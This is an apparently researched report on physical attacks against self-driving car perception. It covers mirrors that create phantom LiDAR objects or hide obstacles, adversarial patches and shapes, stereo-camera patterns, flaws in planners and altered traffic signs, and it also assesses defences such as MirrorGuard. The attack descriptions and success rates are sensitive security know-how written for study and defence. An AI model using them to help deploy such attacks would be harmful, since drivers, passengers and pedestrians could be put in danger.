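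Zhu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the whole detection system and can choose the road, the weather and the vehicle to hide. They needed only one success under these conditions, so their results do not show how often the objects would work on an ordinary road. Only part of the effect comes from reflection, because the camera responds to the printed pattern, which would work just as well on matt paper.

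## How changes to the environment differ from digital perturbations

The printed pattern that misled the camera in the multi-sensor attack comes from a line of research that began with image files. A researcher makes slight digital changes to a photograph that a model classifies correctly, and the model then misclassifies it. Yahia and colleagues place their mirrors in the same family, as a form of "physical-world adversarial example". Digital changes and mirrors both cause software to act on false information, but the error enters at a different stage, which affects which defences can work.

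### Changes too small to see

A digital perturbation is a small computed change made directly to the data a model receives. The attacker looks for the change d that does the following:

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

Here x is the input, such as a photograph of a stop sign, f is the model, and y is the correct answer. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Each dᵢ is the change to one value in the input, and none may exceed the bound e.

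A common bound on changes to an image is e = 8/255. A computer usually stores each pixel's red, green and blue levels as numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Each stored number can therefore rise or fall by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A red pixel with the values 200, 30 and 40 could become 208, 22 and 48, which most people would struggle to tell from the original.

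Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. Imagine a very simple model that multiplies each value by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by the full amount e in the harmful direction, the score changes by

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because most of it cancels out. If all the weights are equally large, the computed change has about 390 times the typical effect of the noise (the square root of 150,528). Real models are more complicated, but an attacker who has the model can calculate how the loss responds to a tiny change in each value, adjust the values slightly in the direction that increases the loss most, and repeat.

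The attacker also needs a way to alter the data between the sensor and the model. Anyone with that much access to a car could do simpler and worse things, such as replacing the whole image. Digital perturbations are therefore less useful for attacking cars directly than for measuring how fragile a model is or as a first step towards a physical attack.

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on LiDAR in nearly the same way, as f(X + Δ), where X is the point cloud and Δ is a set of added points. The attacker may add fewer than 100 points, all within 10 degrees of horizontal angle, but there is no bound on each value.

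Some researchers point out that many earlier digital attacks moved points freely, which can produce point clouds that no LiDAR could record. A LiDAR fires in fixed directions and, in the usual setting, records at most one point per pulse. The researchers' method keeps every added point on one of the LiDAR's beams and changes only its distance from the sensor.

With full knowledge of the detectors, the method hid 84% of cars from PointPillars and 51% from SECOND. It made them report a car on an empty road in only 29% and 18% of scenes, respectively. These tests used recorded KITTI scans. The researchers assumed that a laser would inject the points, but did not try it.

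Yang and colleagues suspect that cars were hard to forge because the method starts by scattering points throughout a car-sized box, while a real car's points lie on its surface. A mirror avoids this problem because it reflects a real car, whose points are already arranged correctly. Even so, CenterPoint rarely recognised the phantom in the Kia recordings as a car.

### Objects that have to work from many viewpoints

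A physical adversarial example is a real object, print or patch that someone has computationally designed to mislead a model. Unlike in a digital perturbation, the attacker can't set the image's pixels directly. As a car approaches a patch, the patch grows in the image, its angle changes and the light on it may shift, so a pattern computed for one photograph can easily stop working.

The usual answer is a method called expectation over transformations, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). The attacker chooses the object z that does the following:

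maximise E[L(f(t(z)), y)], averaged over t from T

Each t is one way of viewing the object, such as from 20 metres away and slightly to the left at dusk. T is the full range of views and how often each one occurs, and E stands for the average. The attacker looks for the object that causes the largest average error across these views. A program can search for it by repeatedly drawing a batch of random views, calculating which change to the object would raise the average loss, and making that change. Tsuruoka and colleagues used this kind of average to compute their retroreflective patches for road signs.

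Changes to the environment usually aren't subject to the bound e used for digital perturbations, because a 3% change in a sign's colour would be lost in shadows and camera noise. In practice, the limits are the size of the object, the materials and the colours a printer can produce, so people can generally see the result.

An average can also hide failures. An object might work in 90% of views and still fail at every distance below 8 metres, and views outside T do not count at all. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AE-Morpher*, add that the search may have trouble settling on a solution, and that the evidence for it with LiDAR comes mainly from small objects such as traffic cones and boxes. (They are a different team from the Zhu, Miao and colleagues who tested drones and radar panels.)

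### Wrong before the model sees it

The difference is easier to see with one more symbol. If s is the scene and M(s) is the sensor's measurement of it, the model receives

- M(s) + d in a digital attack
- M(s with z) when a computed object z is in the scene
- M(s with m) when a mirror m is in the scene

The digital attack changed a correct measurement. With a computed object, the measurement stays correct. The LiDAR measures a strangely shaped ornament where it really is, and the camera records a patch's actual colours, but the model then misinterprets this accurate data. With a mirror, the measurement itself is false, because the LiDAR records a surface where there is none. This error occurs whether or not a model processes the scan.

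Yahia and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the layout of the road and roughly where self-driving vehicles carry their LiDAR. The attacker has no access to the software or its data and can only watch whether the car brakes or swerves, and so does not compute a perturbation from the model.

The false points reach every program that uses the LiDAR, but how each program reacts depends on its model. PointPillars recognised the phantom as a car even less often than CenterPoint did.

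Shadow Hack is intermediate between an object designed to fool a particular detector and an ordinary mirror. Its mirror sheet removes lidar returns from the ground regardless of the vehicle's software, but Kobayashi and colleagues computed the size and position of the resulting gap to make the PointPillars detector report a car there. Another detector, PointRCNN, never reported one.

| | Digital perturbation | Physical adversarial example | Mirror |
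|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The data between sensor and model | The road, a sign or another vehicle | The road or roadside |
| Knowledge of the model | The model itself or a similar one | The model itself, a similar one or its outputs | None |
| What limits the change | The bound e on each value | Size, materials and printable colours | The geometry of reflection |
| Transfer to other models | Often partial | Often partial | The false returns reach all of them, but reactions differ |
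| Persistence as the car moves | Long, if the attacker can recompute it for each frame | Depends on the views used in the search | Only while the reflection fits within the mirror |
| Visibility to people | Almost none | Visible, but may pass for decoration | Visible as a mirror |
| Defence that fits | Adversarial training, protection of the data | Training on such objects, other sensors | Checks on the returns before detection, other sensors |

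The radar panels on the parked Honda are an example of partial transfer, since they also fooled three other detectors, but less often than the detector they were designed for.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues showed 25 people pictures of a cardboard ornament that hides a car from LiDAR detectors. Of the 25, 72% took it for a decoration the owner had chosen, and 84% did not think it could cause a crash. The sample was small and unusual, since 44% described themselves as very familiar with adversarial examples, but the result suggests that an attack can be in plain view without alarming most people.

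### What training can repair

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has already altered. If θ stands for the model's weights, the aim is to

minimise the average of [max L(f_θ(x + d), y)], with |dᵢ| ≤ e

The inner part finds the most harmful small change to each training example. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. This can work because the changed input still contains the information needed to find the correct answer. If no pixel value in a photograph of a stop sign has moved by more than 8 steps, the photograph still clearly shows a stop sign, and the model can learn to treat all such versions alike.

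Suppose a mirror produced exactly the same scan as a real parked car. Any model, however well trained, would have to give the same answer for both scans, so a model that learned to ignore the phantom car would also ignore the real one.

Removing an object from the scan is worse in one respect, because training the model better cannot recover the missing data. When a mirror stands in front of a traffic cone, no light from the LiDAR reaches the cone, so the scan contains no information about it.

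Real scans of mirrors differ slightly from scans of real objects. The phantoms in the Kia recordings were unusually dark and lay entirely behind the board that held the mirror. A model could perhaps learn to use such clues, and earlier scans or a camera would give it more evidence. But a dark phantom can look a lot like a dark car, and learning to discount part of the scan would not reveal what was behind the mirror.

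Retraining with different labels helped more against Shadow Hack, where the detector reported a false car because of something it had learned. The ground points were still missing from the scan after retraining.

### How computed shapes fare against a real sensor

If a computed object depends on fine details, imperfect measurement should make it less effective. *AE-Morpher* computed 200 ornaments for each of two detectors, and all of them hid a car at 15 metres in the digital calculation. The researchers then put the ornaments on a car in a driving simulator and scanned them with a simulated LiDAR. At the same distance, only 46% still hid the car from PointPillars and 58% from PointRCNN.

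Manufacturing cannot explain this loss, because no object had been made yet. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the spacing of the laser beams. The search adjusts the corner points of a jagged surface, but the beams mostly land between the corners. At 50 metres, beams separated by 0.2 degrees are 17.5 centimetres apart, so a small movement of the car can change which bumps the LiDAR measures.

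The team then rebuilt the shapes with flat faces, so that a beam landing slightly off target would give nearly the same measurement. The table gives the share of ornaments that still hid the car:

| Distance | PointPillars, original | PointPillars, rebuilt | PointRCNN, original | PointRCNN, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 46.5% | 51.5% | 38.5% | 41% |
| 14 m | 45.5% | 65% | 55% | 80% |
| 15 m | 46% | 84% | 58% | 80% |
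| 16 m | 34.5% | 41% | 44.5% | 50.5% |

Rebuilding the shapes helped most at 15 metres against PointPillars and at 14 metres against PointRCNN. The shapes were designed for a distance of 15 metres, and at 16 metres the rebuilt ones worked about half as often against PointPillars as they did at 15.

The attack appears to work better in the moving tests. As a simulated LiDAR approached from 10 metres to 2 metres, five original ornaments hid the car in 43% to 68% of scans, and their rebuilt versions hid it in 92% to 100%. These five may have been among the better ornaments, so the figures don't show how well a typical one would work.

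The researchers tested cardboard versions on real cars, moving a 16-channel LiDAR slowly towards them from about 12 metres away. PointPillars missed the car in 71.4% of scans at night and a different car in 80.8% of scans by day. In the night test, it always detected the car when the cardboard had an ordinary shape, so the effect came from the computed shape.

The low detection threshold makes these results more convincing. In the simulator tests, PointPillars counted a car as detected at any score above 0.1, so a hidden car had to score 0.1 or lower. Zhu, Miao and colleagues used a much easier standard for hiding a car in their drone tests.

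### When the sensors are right

In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, described an attack on a production car in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The researchers put a few small stickers on the road at a junction. The lane-keeping function of a Tesla Model S detected them as a lane marking and steered the car towards the oncoming lane.

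The stickers did not need to be reflective. The camera recorded them correctly, but the system misinterpreted them, as happens with other physical adversarial examples. The error also turned the steering wheel, so this result is stronger evidence about driving than most of the sign and LiDAR tests, in which researchers examined only the detector's output.

The error can also occur after perception, in planning. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for cases in which a vehicle correctly perceives everything around it but stops for no good reason. They examined the part of the planner that decides, for example, whether to keep going or change lanes.

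One flaw was in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. To avoid scraping objects, the planner kept a fixed 0.4 metres from each obstacle, including obstacles outside the lane. If a lane is 2.7 metres wide and cardboard boxes sit just beyond both edges, the planner subtracts 0.4 metres on each side, leaving 1.9 metres. The software's default vehicle width is 2.11 metres, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops and stays there.

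Wan and colleagues found such flaws with a program called PlanFuzz, which rearranges objects around the vehicle while following a rule, such as keeping all stationary objects off the road. If the planner stops anyway, it has made a mistake. The program uses the planner's source code to measure how close each arrangement came to triggering a stop, then modifies the most promising ones.

"Too Afraid to Drive" describes nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the vehicle stop permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could cause an emergency stop. The researchers demonstrated three cases using simulation and data recorded by real vehicles. They did not test commercial robotaxis, whose planners may have different rules.

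Adversarial training would not help here because these planners are hand-written rules rather than trained models. Cleaning the point cloud would not help either because the boxes are real, so the developers have to correct the rule.

A flaw of this kind could also make mirrors more of a problem, because an overcautious planner might treat even a seemingly harmless phantom beside the lane like one of the boxes. Neither mirror study on the Kia tested this.

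### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

Stereo cameras are the nearest camera equivalent to the LiDAR mirror problem. They estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and the distance is

Z = F × B / p

where F is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras, and p is the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a car 15 metres away shifts by 20 pixels.

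To measure the shift between the two pictures, the software has to find the same spot in both. This is difficult on a striped surface because the stripes look alike. If the stripes are 5 pixels apart and the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, it measures a shift of 25 or 15 pixels instead of 20. The car then appears to be 12 or 20 metres away instead of 15.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a study by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of the vehicle appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi points out that a fence with regular stripes can have the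 same effect without any attacker. The announcement gives no success rates, and the team will present the full study in November 2026.

Like a mirror, the pattern produces a false distance that later software may treat as a measurement, and it does not have to be computed for a particular model. Unlike with a mirror, both pictures are accurate. The error arises when the software compares them, so better software can correct it more directly. Rampazzi's team changed the depth calculation instead of just adding training examples.

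Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that repeated computed textures misled stereo models in digital tests but performed poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures improved the patches, which suggests that repetition alone is not always enough. In the Florida result, by contrast, a simple pattern was sufficient, though the cameras, models and patterns may have differed too much for a direct comparison.

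*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also describes a patch based on general features, including repeated blocks and sharp detail, instead of computed pixels. In the physical test, the cameras were 1.8 metres above the ground and 0.3 metres apart. The researchers had no LiDAR to measure the true distance, so they used an estimate as their reference, which makes the size of the errors less certain.

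*DepthVanish* suggests adversarial training and combining several depth-estimation methods as defences. Adversarial training is more promising here than with a mirror, because the rest of the two pictures may show which match is right.

### Changing viewpoints and distances

A frequent objection to physical attacks is that they work only from certain positions, while a moving car's view of an object keeps changing. There is good evidence for this with flat patches. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, consider such patches inevitably limited when angles and distances vary, and covered a whole vehicle with a computed texture instead. Many of the *AE-Morpher* ornaments failed after a change of one metre, which also supports the objection.

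But newer attacks work under a wider range of conditions. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, computed a texture for a three-dimensional object, accounting for how it would appear to each of two cameras. An earlier version, *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, reports that the texture worked under varying light, weather and viewpoints, in simulation and in real stereo pictures. It also reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full driving stack. If these results hold up, the objection is becoming weaker for computed textures, at least against stereo cameras.

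It also matters whether the attack hides an object or adds one. To hide a car, an attack has to keep working until it is too late to brake. In the daytime test of the cardboard ornament, the LiDAR moved from 12 metres to 3 metres, and the detector missed the car in 80.8% of scans. At 50 km/h, a vehicle would cover those 9 metres in about six scans. If the scans were independent, the detector would miss the car in all six only 28% of the time. Misses probably come in runs, which raises that figure, and a tracker might need more than one detection before it reports a car. Even so, the chance of a crash is much lower than the 80% miss rate per scan.

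An attack that adds a phantom object may need only a few consecutive scans to make a car brake, so a mirror can be dangerous even though its phantom lasts only a fraction of a second at town speeds.

Better computation can widen the range over which a shape or texture works, as the rebuilt ornaments show, but not the range of a fixed flat mirror of a given size, because geometry determines where the reflection is visible.

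## What is known from vehicles in ordinary use

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberate attack using a mirror or other reflective object against a self-driving vehicle in public service. The evidence about production vehicles comes instead from accidental reflections, reflective clothing and altered traffic signs.

### Interference with robotaxis

People do interfere with robotaxis, but with much simpler methods. Landymore mentions in *Putting Mirrors on Traffic Cones Causes Self-Driving Cars to Melt Down* that activists disabled Waymo cars by placing a traffic cone on the bonnet. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that a man in San Francisco tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi with passengers inside in 2024, which effectively disabled it. She also describes a six-minute attack in which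 a man punched a Waymo car's windows and tried to lift the vehicle. The software keeps the car still when someone is close to it, and Waymo told the passengers it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby.

A phantom works because of the same caution, but a person can get the same result by standing in front of the car, without a mirror or any planning. This may be one reason no mirror attack is publicly known.

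An attack could also have gone unnoticed. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles, but this doesn't cover a car that brakes for a phantom object and drives on without crashing. When Bouferroum and colleagues simulated a car turning past its own reflection, every stop lasted less than two seconds, short enough to look like ordinary hesitation to anyone watching. The operator could find the false points in its LiDAR recordings, but outsiders don't have access to them.

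Robotaxis have braked suddenly for no visible reason, sometimes hard enough to injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarises a TechCrunch investigation from September 2026, which found that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had caused dozens of injuries to their own test drivers the year before. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Engadget's account doesn't link these stops to reflections, and exhaust fumes or a software fault could also cause them.

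Engadget also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, as finding that self-driving vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road. The source is probably the planner study by Wan and colleagues, which found flaws in two open-source driving programs but did not measure how often vehicles in service make such stops.

In 2026, Waymo recalled vehicles after several had driven into flooded streets. Engadget's report gives no technical cause. Reflection could conceivably have played a part, because still water can reflect LiDAR beams away from the sensor and leave a gap in the point cloud. But the cars could also have detected the water correctly and misjudged its depth.

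### Phantoms in glass

Glass buildings produce phantoms even without an attacker. *Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026), which calls them ghosts, has the largest collection of examples. It has 24,412 labelled LiDAR frames, recorded at ten places with a lot of glass, four indoors and six outdoors. The outdoor places included building entrances, glass façades and glass-lined walkways. The sensor stood 3 to 20 metres from the glass.

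To measure how often phantoms are reported as pedestrians, the researchers recorded a separate set of 102 frames with one to three pedestrians near glass and ran PV-RCNN, a detector trained on KITTI, on them. A LiDAR pulse that meets glass can produce several echoes, and the result depends on how many the sensor keeps. The detector reported 75.8% of the phantoms as pedestrians when the sensor kept the two strongest echoes, and 67.9% when it kept three.

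These rates are far higher than those in the Kia recordings, where CenterPoint labelled the phantom a car in 6% of scans. The size of the reflector probably explains much of the difference, since a glass wall can reflect a whole person, while a few mirror tiles show only part of a car. The sensor also produced much denser scans than the Kia's LiDAR, measuring in 512 by 400 directions per frame.

The figures measure how easily a detector can mistake a phantom for a person, but not how often phantoms occur in traffic, because the researchers chose places where they expected to find them. Of the 102 frames, 71 came from indoor scenes and the other 31 from a single outdoor scene.

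Phantoms also made localisation less accurate. On a 23.4-metre test route, partly along an office corridor with glass railings and doors, the estimated position was wrong by an average of 0.72 metres with two echoes per pulse and 1.55 metres with three. Both errors are well above the 0.29 metres at which a car can leave its lane on an ordinary road. The error fell to 0.25 metres when the researchers removed the points they had identified as false, so the phantoms caused most of it.

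According to Ikeda and colleagues, phantoms have become more common as LiDARs have improved. A more sensitive receiver detects real objects farther away, but it also picks up faint echoes reflected off windows, many of which an older sensor would have missed.

Most phantom objects seen in shop windows should have little effect on a car's driving. A phantom always appears behind the reflecting surface, so one in a façade beside the road appears to be inside the building, outside the car's path. Software with a detailed map could discard a pedestrian who appears to be inside a building.

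When a person crosses the pavement towards a shop window, their reflection appears to walk towards the glass from the other side, and therefore towards the road. Software that predicts where pedestrians are going might expect the reflection to step out in front of the car. Ikeda and colleagues warn of such false predictions but did not test for them on a vehicle.

There is much less evidence on other surfaces. The same study includes pictures of phantoms reflected in water and metal, which its software also identified, but it gives no rates for either. It leaves rain and fog to later work. At close range, a phantom reflected in a shiny lorry should be a fairly minor problem, because it lies behind the lorry's side and a car that avoids the lorry will usually avoid the phantom too. The reflection of a more distant object could still appear in the lane beyond the lorry.

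Waymo's safety record suggests that reflections from ordinary windows do not regularly cause crashes, though they could still cause many unnecessary stops. Its cars have driven about 220 million miles without a driver, according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, many of them in cities full of glass. Engadget cites an estimate from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, that these cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in the previous year.

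### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

The best evidence that a reflective material can affect braking in production cars comes from an IIHS study of automatic emergency braking. These driver-assistance systems brake when a collision seems imminent, but a human drives and remains responsible. The study used the kind of reflective material that people wear to be seen, and did not involve an attack on the cars.

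For *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), researchers drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, towards an adult-sized dummy at 40 km/h in the dark. The dummy crossed the road from the near side in some runs and from the far side in others. It wore one of four outfits:

- black clothing
- black clothing with a retroreflective running jacket
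- black clothing with retroreflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and major joints
- white clothing

The researchers tested the crossing with no street lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends. They used low beams for every combination and also tested high beams with the black outfit on the unlit road.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of 55 runs (about 46), the Mazda in 88% of 59 (about 52) and the Subaru in 2% of 53 (about 1). These totals cover all four outfits, so they don't measure the effect of reflective material. They also count any contact as a collision, even if the car had almost stopped.

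The average speed reductions, which IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists for each outfit, are more informative. With low beams, the Honda and the Mazda slowed by these amounts before impact:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
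| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The problem was clearest with the Mazda under 20 lux. When the dummy wore plain black, the car slowed from 40 km/h to an average of about 6 km/h, but when strips were added to the same clothing, it didn't slow at all. The Honda's zero on the unlit road means little because the car didn't slow for any outfit there. With street lighting, it slowed for black and white clothing but never for the strips or the jacket.

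On the unlit road, the Mazda slowed by 53% for the reflective jacket, compared with 30% for plain black. Retroreflective material therefore doesn't always make a pedestrian harder for such a system to detect. The arrangement of the bright areas seems to matter, at least for this car.

Kidd, who led the study, explains that strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have detected separate bright segments rather than a complete human shape. This is plausible because a dark sweatshirt almost disappears between bright strips at night, but the researchers could not inspect the software, and IIHS describes the cause as unclear.

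The Subaru stopped completely in every run except one. In that run, with the strips under 10 lux, it still slowed by more than 80%. Strips can therefore interfere with some production systems, while another on sale in the same year can handle them almost perfectly.

The study is small, with at most three runs for each combination of outfit, lighting and crossing direction. The researchers skipped the third run if the car hardly slowed in both of the first two runs, or nearly stopped in both. The dummy also wore its reflective strips on black clothing, whereas road workers normally wear them on fluorescent orange or yellow. IIHS calls for further tests with actual safety equipment.

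The study lists cameras on all three systems, radar on two, and LiDAR on none. The Subaru was probably the one without radar, because its EyeSight system relies on a pair of cameras. If so, the two cars with radar did far worse than the one without. A second kind of sensor evidently doesn't guarantee that a car will brake, though this result doesn't show that radar is harmful.

### Altered signs and production cars

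Researchers have tested attacks on production cars more thoroughly with traffic signs than with mirrors. The 2019 study *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

A larger study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), found much less success with three published sticker attacks on four cars from 2023 and 2024. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who tested reflected sunlight. The researchers chose the cars from five popular models made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but didn't disclose which ones they tested, to protect the manufacturers.

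The stickers were meant to make a sign undetectable. Because the cars' software is secret, the team computed each sticker pattern against two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also work on the cars. They drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs at 5 mph on a car park roof in bright afternoon light. Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, each tested in three runs.

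The attack succeeded in every run for two of the 30 combinations, both with a stop sign and the same car, and failed in every run for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on detectors the attacks were not designed for.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is how the cars store signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after 60 seconds, and kept it in memory until they had passed it. Ordinary tracking software drops an object far sooner once it can no longer detect it.

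A sign is much harder to hide when a car has several chances to read it and needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has five separate chances, and a sticker defeats each one with a probability of 80%. The sticker must work all five times to hide the sign, and the probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An attack with the same success rate has to work only once in five chances to make the car register a false sign, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%.

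The team measured the same effect. One attack, RP2, hid the stop sign in 56.8% of cases averaged over distances up to 30 metres, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. Accounting for the car's memory lowered the estimated success rate to 6.6%, since hiding the sign almost every time beyond 20 metres was of little use if the car could read it later.

But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not keep its stop sign in memory also resisted all six attacks. Its detector may have differed too much from the public ones for the attacks to work, or its developers may have trained it on more varied signs.

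Some reflective attacks have worked better on production cars. In night-time tests by Tsuruoka and colleagues, a retroreflective patch made the sign readers in two production cars fail in more than half of the runs. A patch that stays bright in the headlights for most of the approach gives the car few clear views of the sign to store. The larger study tested its stickers only in daylight, so the two results don't contradict each other.

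### From Autoware to commercial fleets

The sign study shows that a published attack can work well on software that researchers can download and then fail on nearly every product they try. Mirror results obtained with Autoware therefore may not apply to commercial vehicles.

But the reasons for failure don't fully apply to mirrors. A sticker has to fool a particular detector, whereas a commercial vehicle with LiDAR should receive a mirror's false returns whatever software it runs. The later processing could differ, including how long a cluster must last before the planner brakes and whether data from other sensors can override it.

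A longer memory might keep the car stopped for longer, because in the simulated Autoware drives the car moved off once the tracker had dropped the phantom. It might also allow the software to require more evidence before accepting an obstacle, and so never react to a phantom that lasts only a few scans, but the software would then also react later to real obstacles.

The sensors also differ. The main detector on the Kia used only LiDAR, while Waymo's and Zoox's robotaxis combine LiDAR with cameras and radar. Tesla's robotaxis have no LiDAR. TechRadar reports that Waymo uses detailed maps, whereas Tesla relies more on the car's computer as it drives.

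More sensors would help against a mirror only if they gave conflicting readings of the phantom. Waymo's cars carry LiDARs in several positions, but any two that detect the reflection will place the phantom in the same spot. The different positions would help mainly when the reflection falls outside the mirror's edges as viewed from one of the LiDARs.

No operator is known to have published a test of how its driverless vehicles respond to mirrors. The companies may have run such tests privately, since vehicles routinely encounter glass and polished metal on the road.

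### Do mirrors favour cameras?

When the mirror tests on the Kia became public, some commentators took them as support for Tesla's decision not to use LiDAR, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, calls a "crutch". Landymore jokes that Musk must be laughing, but also points out that sunlight can blind cameras.

His account exaggerates the result. He writes that the cars tried to drive through traffic cones hidden by mirrors, but the Kia was standing still in all the cone tests.

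The argument for using cameras without LiDAR has a sound basis. LiDAR measures distance by timing laser pulses, and a mirror can make it report a false distance or an obstacle that isn't there. A vehicle without LiDAR can't stop because of these errors. If software brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, adding sensors will also make it brake more often for obstacles that aren't there.

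A camera facing a mirror can record a convincing image of a reflected car, and the software has to estimate that car's distance. If the software treats the reflection as a real scene, it will probably place the car behind the mirror, much as a LiDAR would. Nobody has published a test of whether Tesla's software makes this mistake.

Cameras offer even less of an advantage when a mirror hides an object. The mirror in the Kia tests was opaque, so it would have blocked a camera's view of the cone as well. A camera-only car would have to detect the mirror itself, by its frame or by something odd in the reflection.

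Cars without LiDAR also brake for obstacles that aren't there. NHTSA investigated Tesla, whose production cars have no LiDAR, for four years over such phantom braking, according to Engadget. The regulator has also examined how Tesla's driving software performs in poor visibility, when a working LiDAR or radar could measure distances that a camera can't.

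## Countermeasures and how well they have been tested

Most published LiDAR defences are designed to detect laser light that an attacker sends into the sensor. They do poorly against mirrors because a mirror reflects the sensor's own pulse. Software written specifically for mirrors has removed nearly all the phantom points from the Kia recordings, but nobody has published a test of it on a real self-driving car.

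### Why defences against injected light miss a mirror

CARLO, a defence from 2020, looks for beams that pass through a supposedly solid object, as they would through a fake car created with laser light. Shadow-Catcher checks the object's shadow. ADoPT, from 2023, checks whether an object's points move consistently from one scan to the next.

A phantom in a mirror should pass all three checks. The real car blocks reflected beams just as it would block direct ones, so its mirror image includes a shadow. The phantom also moves smoothly because its motion matches the real car's.

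Bouferroum and colleagues tested the three checks on 191 phantom objects from the Kia recordings. CARLO and ADoPT missed all 191 when the researchers drew a tight box around each phantom's points. With a box the size of a whole car, CARLO caught two. At one typical setting, Shadow-Catcher flagged 68% of the phantoms, but it also flagged every comparable real car in a simulation, so its alarms did not distinguish phantoms from real cars.

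The team rebuilt these checks from the published descriptions and read CARLO's thresholds off graphs, so the original programs might give slightly different counts. But a large error is unlikely, because the same result follows from the optics.

High brightness is no better as a warning sign. Yahia and colleagues proposed training a network to recognise each point's "optical fingerprint", on the theory that a return that looks too perfect probably came from a mirror. The recordings contradict this, at least for brightness. A randomly chosen phantom point is brighter than a randomly chosen other point only about 13% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

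Darkness is a much better clue, but it isn't enough by itself. A darkness threshold that catches 59% of the phantom points also catches 5% of the real ones, or roughly 5,000 per scan. Many of these would be on dark asphalt, in shadow or on dark-coloured objects.

### How MirrorGuard finds a phantom

MirrorGuard, the program that Bouferroum and colleagues describe in their preprint, combines darkness with the geometry of reflection. It filters the point cloud before the detector or the occupancy grid receives it, and it contains no trained model. For each scan, the program works as follows:

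1. It fits a plane to the ground, sets the ground points aside and groups the remaining points into clusters.
2. It picks out clusters that are flat, upright and bright compared with other surfaces at the same distance. These are possible mirrors.
3. It finds structures that lie beyond one of these surfaces and within its outline, as seen from the sensor.
4. It follows each such structure over several scans to check that it persists, that it is dark, and that its points lie where an opaque surface would hide any real object.
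5. It deletes the points of confirmed phantoms, along with neighbouring points that fit the same reflection.

Smaller or sparser structures go through separate checks. For the main check, the program gives each structure a score:

s = min(n, 30) × w × ln(1 + m) / (√r × (1 + (k / 0.25)²))

Here n is the number of scans in which the structure has appeared, w is the share of the structure that lies within the surface's outline, m is the number of points in the structure and r is its distance in metres. k is the structure's brightness divided by that of other surfaces at a similar distance.

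The term with k has the largest effect. The final bracket is 1.36 for a phantom with k = 0.15, about the value in the recordings, and 17 for a structure of ordinary brightness, where k is 1. All else being equal, the phantom's score is therefore 12.5 times higher.

The program confirms a structure after at least four scans if its score is high enough or if it is exceptionally dark. The program sets both thresholds from the first six seconds of one drive. The score threshold is twice the highest score any structure reached in the second half of that period.

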